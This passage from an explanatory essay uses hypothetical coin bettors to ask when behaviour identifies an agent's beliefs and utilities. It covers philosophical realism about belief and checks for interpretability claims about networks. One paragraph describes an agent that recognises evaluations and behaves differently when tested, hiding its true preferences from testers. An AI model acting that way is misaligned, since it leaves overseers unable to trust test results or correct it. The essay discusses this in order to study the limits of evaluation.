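- The compound bettor also wants points, but its only hypothesis is the compound process that averages the two coins.
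- The lopsided bettor is the lopsided learner from earlier, with the prior (0.8, 0.2) and points worth 0.625 or 2.5 depending on the coin.
- The cautious bettor has a credal set. On every toss, the chance of heads can be up to 0.1 above or below the even-handed bettor's forecast, and the bettor prepares for the worst.
- The memorizing bettor has a table of the even-handed bettor's choices after every history of up to ten tosses. After that, it looks up the last ten tosses.

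The tester now offers tickets that pay one point if the next toss lands on a given face. The table shows the most each bettor would pay.

| Bettor | Heads, before any toss | Tails, before any toss | Heads, after one head | Heads, after 15 heads and then 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, compound or lopsided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Memorizing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

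Paired tickets expose the cautious bettor, whose prices for heads and tails add up to 0.8 instead of 1. (This assumes that the bettor doesn't suspect the toss of depending on which ticket it buys.)

A longer sequence exposes the memorizing bettor, which has lost track of the first 15 heads. A bigger table would pass a longer test, but the number of histories doubles with every toss, and a table covering 100 tosses would need more than 10³⁰ entries. However, a table with one price for each lead of heads over tails needs only about 20 entries, because the prices barely change once the lead passes ten. In practice, no sequence of tosses would distinguish this table from the even-handed bettor, so the tester has ruled out a table of histories but not this smaller one.

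The even-handed, compound and lopsided bettors agree on every bet about the tosses, at any odds. A tester who only wants to predict which of these bets the bettor will accept doesn't need to find out which of the three it is.

The tester then lets the bettor pay to swap the coin for the other one before the first toss, without learning which is which. As with the buttons from earlier, the even-handed bettor is indifferent, while the lopsided bettor wants the coin on which its points are worth more. If the lopsided bettor gets one free guess afterward, it will pay up to 0.49 points for the swap. The compound description yields no prediction until someone specifies how the swap affects the compound process.

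The tester was right to stop when the question was about bets, but that answer doesn't extend to swaps. A description can be good enough for everything a system can do today and still fail when the system gains a new ability. This can happen when someone gives a language model new tools or permissions. One precaution is to list the actions the system might gain and check whether the remaining descriptions predict different behavior for any of them. If they do, it is better to offer the system that action in a test first.

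Even this won't work if the system behaves differently in tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when an agent can recognize an evaluation and testers see only a finite amount of its behavior, that behavior may not be enough to identify its objective. A sixth bettor might refuse to pay for the swap whenever it detects a test and pay for it otherwise, so all of the tester's results would point to the even-handed bettor.

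### Is one of the descriptions true?

Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything more to find out once several descriptions imply the same preferences. *Constructivists* hold that probabilities and utilities only summarize an agent's preferences, so the remaining descriptions differ only in notation. *Realists* hold that beliefs are real states of the agent that help cause its preferences, so one description can be true and another false.

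Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences don't even show whether an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Suppose we replace each probability p with the number 9p + 1, so that impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. These numbers don't add up as probabilities do. But we can also change the rule for valuing a bet. For each possible outcome, we multiply its utility u by the new number and then subtract u:

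(9p + 1) × u − u = 9 × p × u.

The total is nine times the expected utility, so the agent ranks all bets as before. Zynda responded by treating as real only what all such representations share, which is the agent's ranking of events from less to more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a mere ranking of beliefs leaves out too much. People choose instantly between staking a prize on simple arithmetic and staking it on a wild conspiracy theory, but they hesitate between two theories that are about equally wild. A natural explanation is that the beliefs in the second pair are closer in strength, which a ranking doesn't show.

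They also argue that something can fit a description without having the states it describes. A cash machine, for example, fits the description of a bank teller who never gets tired. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Using a theorem to infer his beliefs from his preferences would still yield his old beliefs.

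The claim that an agent has the beliefs such a theorem assigns to it is therefore either empirical, in which case it needs evidence beyond the agent's preferences, or true by definition, in which case it may have nothing to do with what people ordinarily mean by belief. Much of Meacham and Weisberg's evidence concerns human irrationality, such as driving across town to save $10 on groceries but not on a computer, and has little bearing on trained networks. But a network can just as easily fit a description without having the states it describes.

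Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* takes a position between these extremes. It counts two theories as notational variants if we can translate beliefs into beliefs and utilities into utilities, separately and value by value, without changing any preferences. Similarly, we normally measure lengths with numbers that add when we lay two rods end to end, but numbers that multiply would describe the same lengths. Zynda's example passes Elliott's test, but the lopsided bettor fails it because no translation of utilities alone could turn one point into 0.625 with one coin and 2.5 with the other. On Elliott's view, the even-handed and lopsided bettors therefore have different psychologies even if all their preferences are the same.

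The coin swap suggests that much of this dispute is avoidable. A constructivist who cares about predictions should also care about predictions for new actions and for edits to a network's activations, which is a reason to distinguish the two bettors. A realist who believes that one description is true should be able to name an action or an edit for which its prediction differs from the other's. In the remaining cases, such as 9p + 1, the two versions make the same predictions about every possible experiment, so an investigator can safely treat the difference between them as notation.

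### Checking a claim to have found the structure

A good first check is to test the method on systems where the right answer is already known. For example, a researcher could build networks that implement the five bettors, remove the labels and ask a colleague to use the method to identify them. If the method finds two coins in the memorizing network, it is too permissive, like the flexible maps that fitted untrained language models.

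Training a network to copy the lopsided bettor's bets doesn't plant the lopsided structure, because the even-handed bettor makes the same bets. The researcher has to include swaps in the training or program the structure in directly. Recovering the planted structure is only partly reassuring, since planted structure may be tidier than anything ordinary training produces.

The next check is whether the description predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to find it. Someone who claims that a bettor is lopsided should write down the most it will pay for the swap before anyone offers it. If the bettor then pays up to 0.49 points, that is strong support, and if it pays nothing, the claim is wrong. A thousand more bets at new odds wouldn't distinguish the three remaining descriptions, because all of them would pass.

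Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when they rest on different assumptions. Two reward-inference methods that assume the same wrong discount factor may agree closely and both be wrong. A clean result from either one doesn't rule this out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined when the assumed model of behavior is false, but it may not be the agent's own. Evidence from bets, activations and checkpoints is less likely to share the same flaw. If the methods disagree, at least one of their assumptions must be false.

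A report of a recovered structure should include the identified set, the assumptions behind it and the range of answers it allows. Besides the five bettors listed, the bets are compatible with every other prior over the two coins that gives some weight to both, as long as the value of a point changes to match. All these descriptions give a price of 0.625 for a heads ticket after one head, but the price of the swap could be anything from zero to just under 0.75, the most the bettor could expect to win with its one guess. A tester can therefore conclude that the bettor wouldn't pay 0.8 for the swap, but would have to offer it at 0.3 to find out whether the bettor would pay that.
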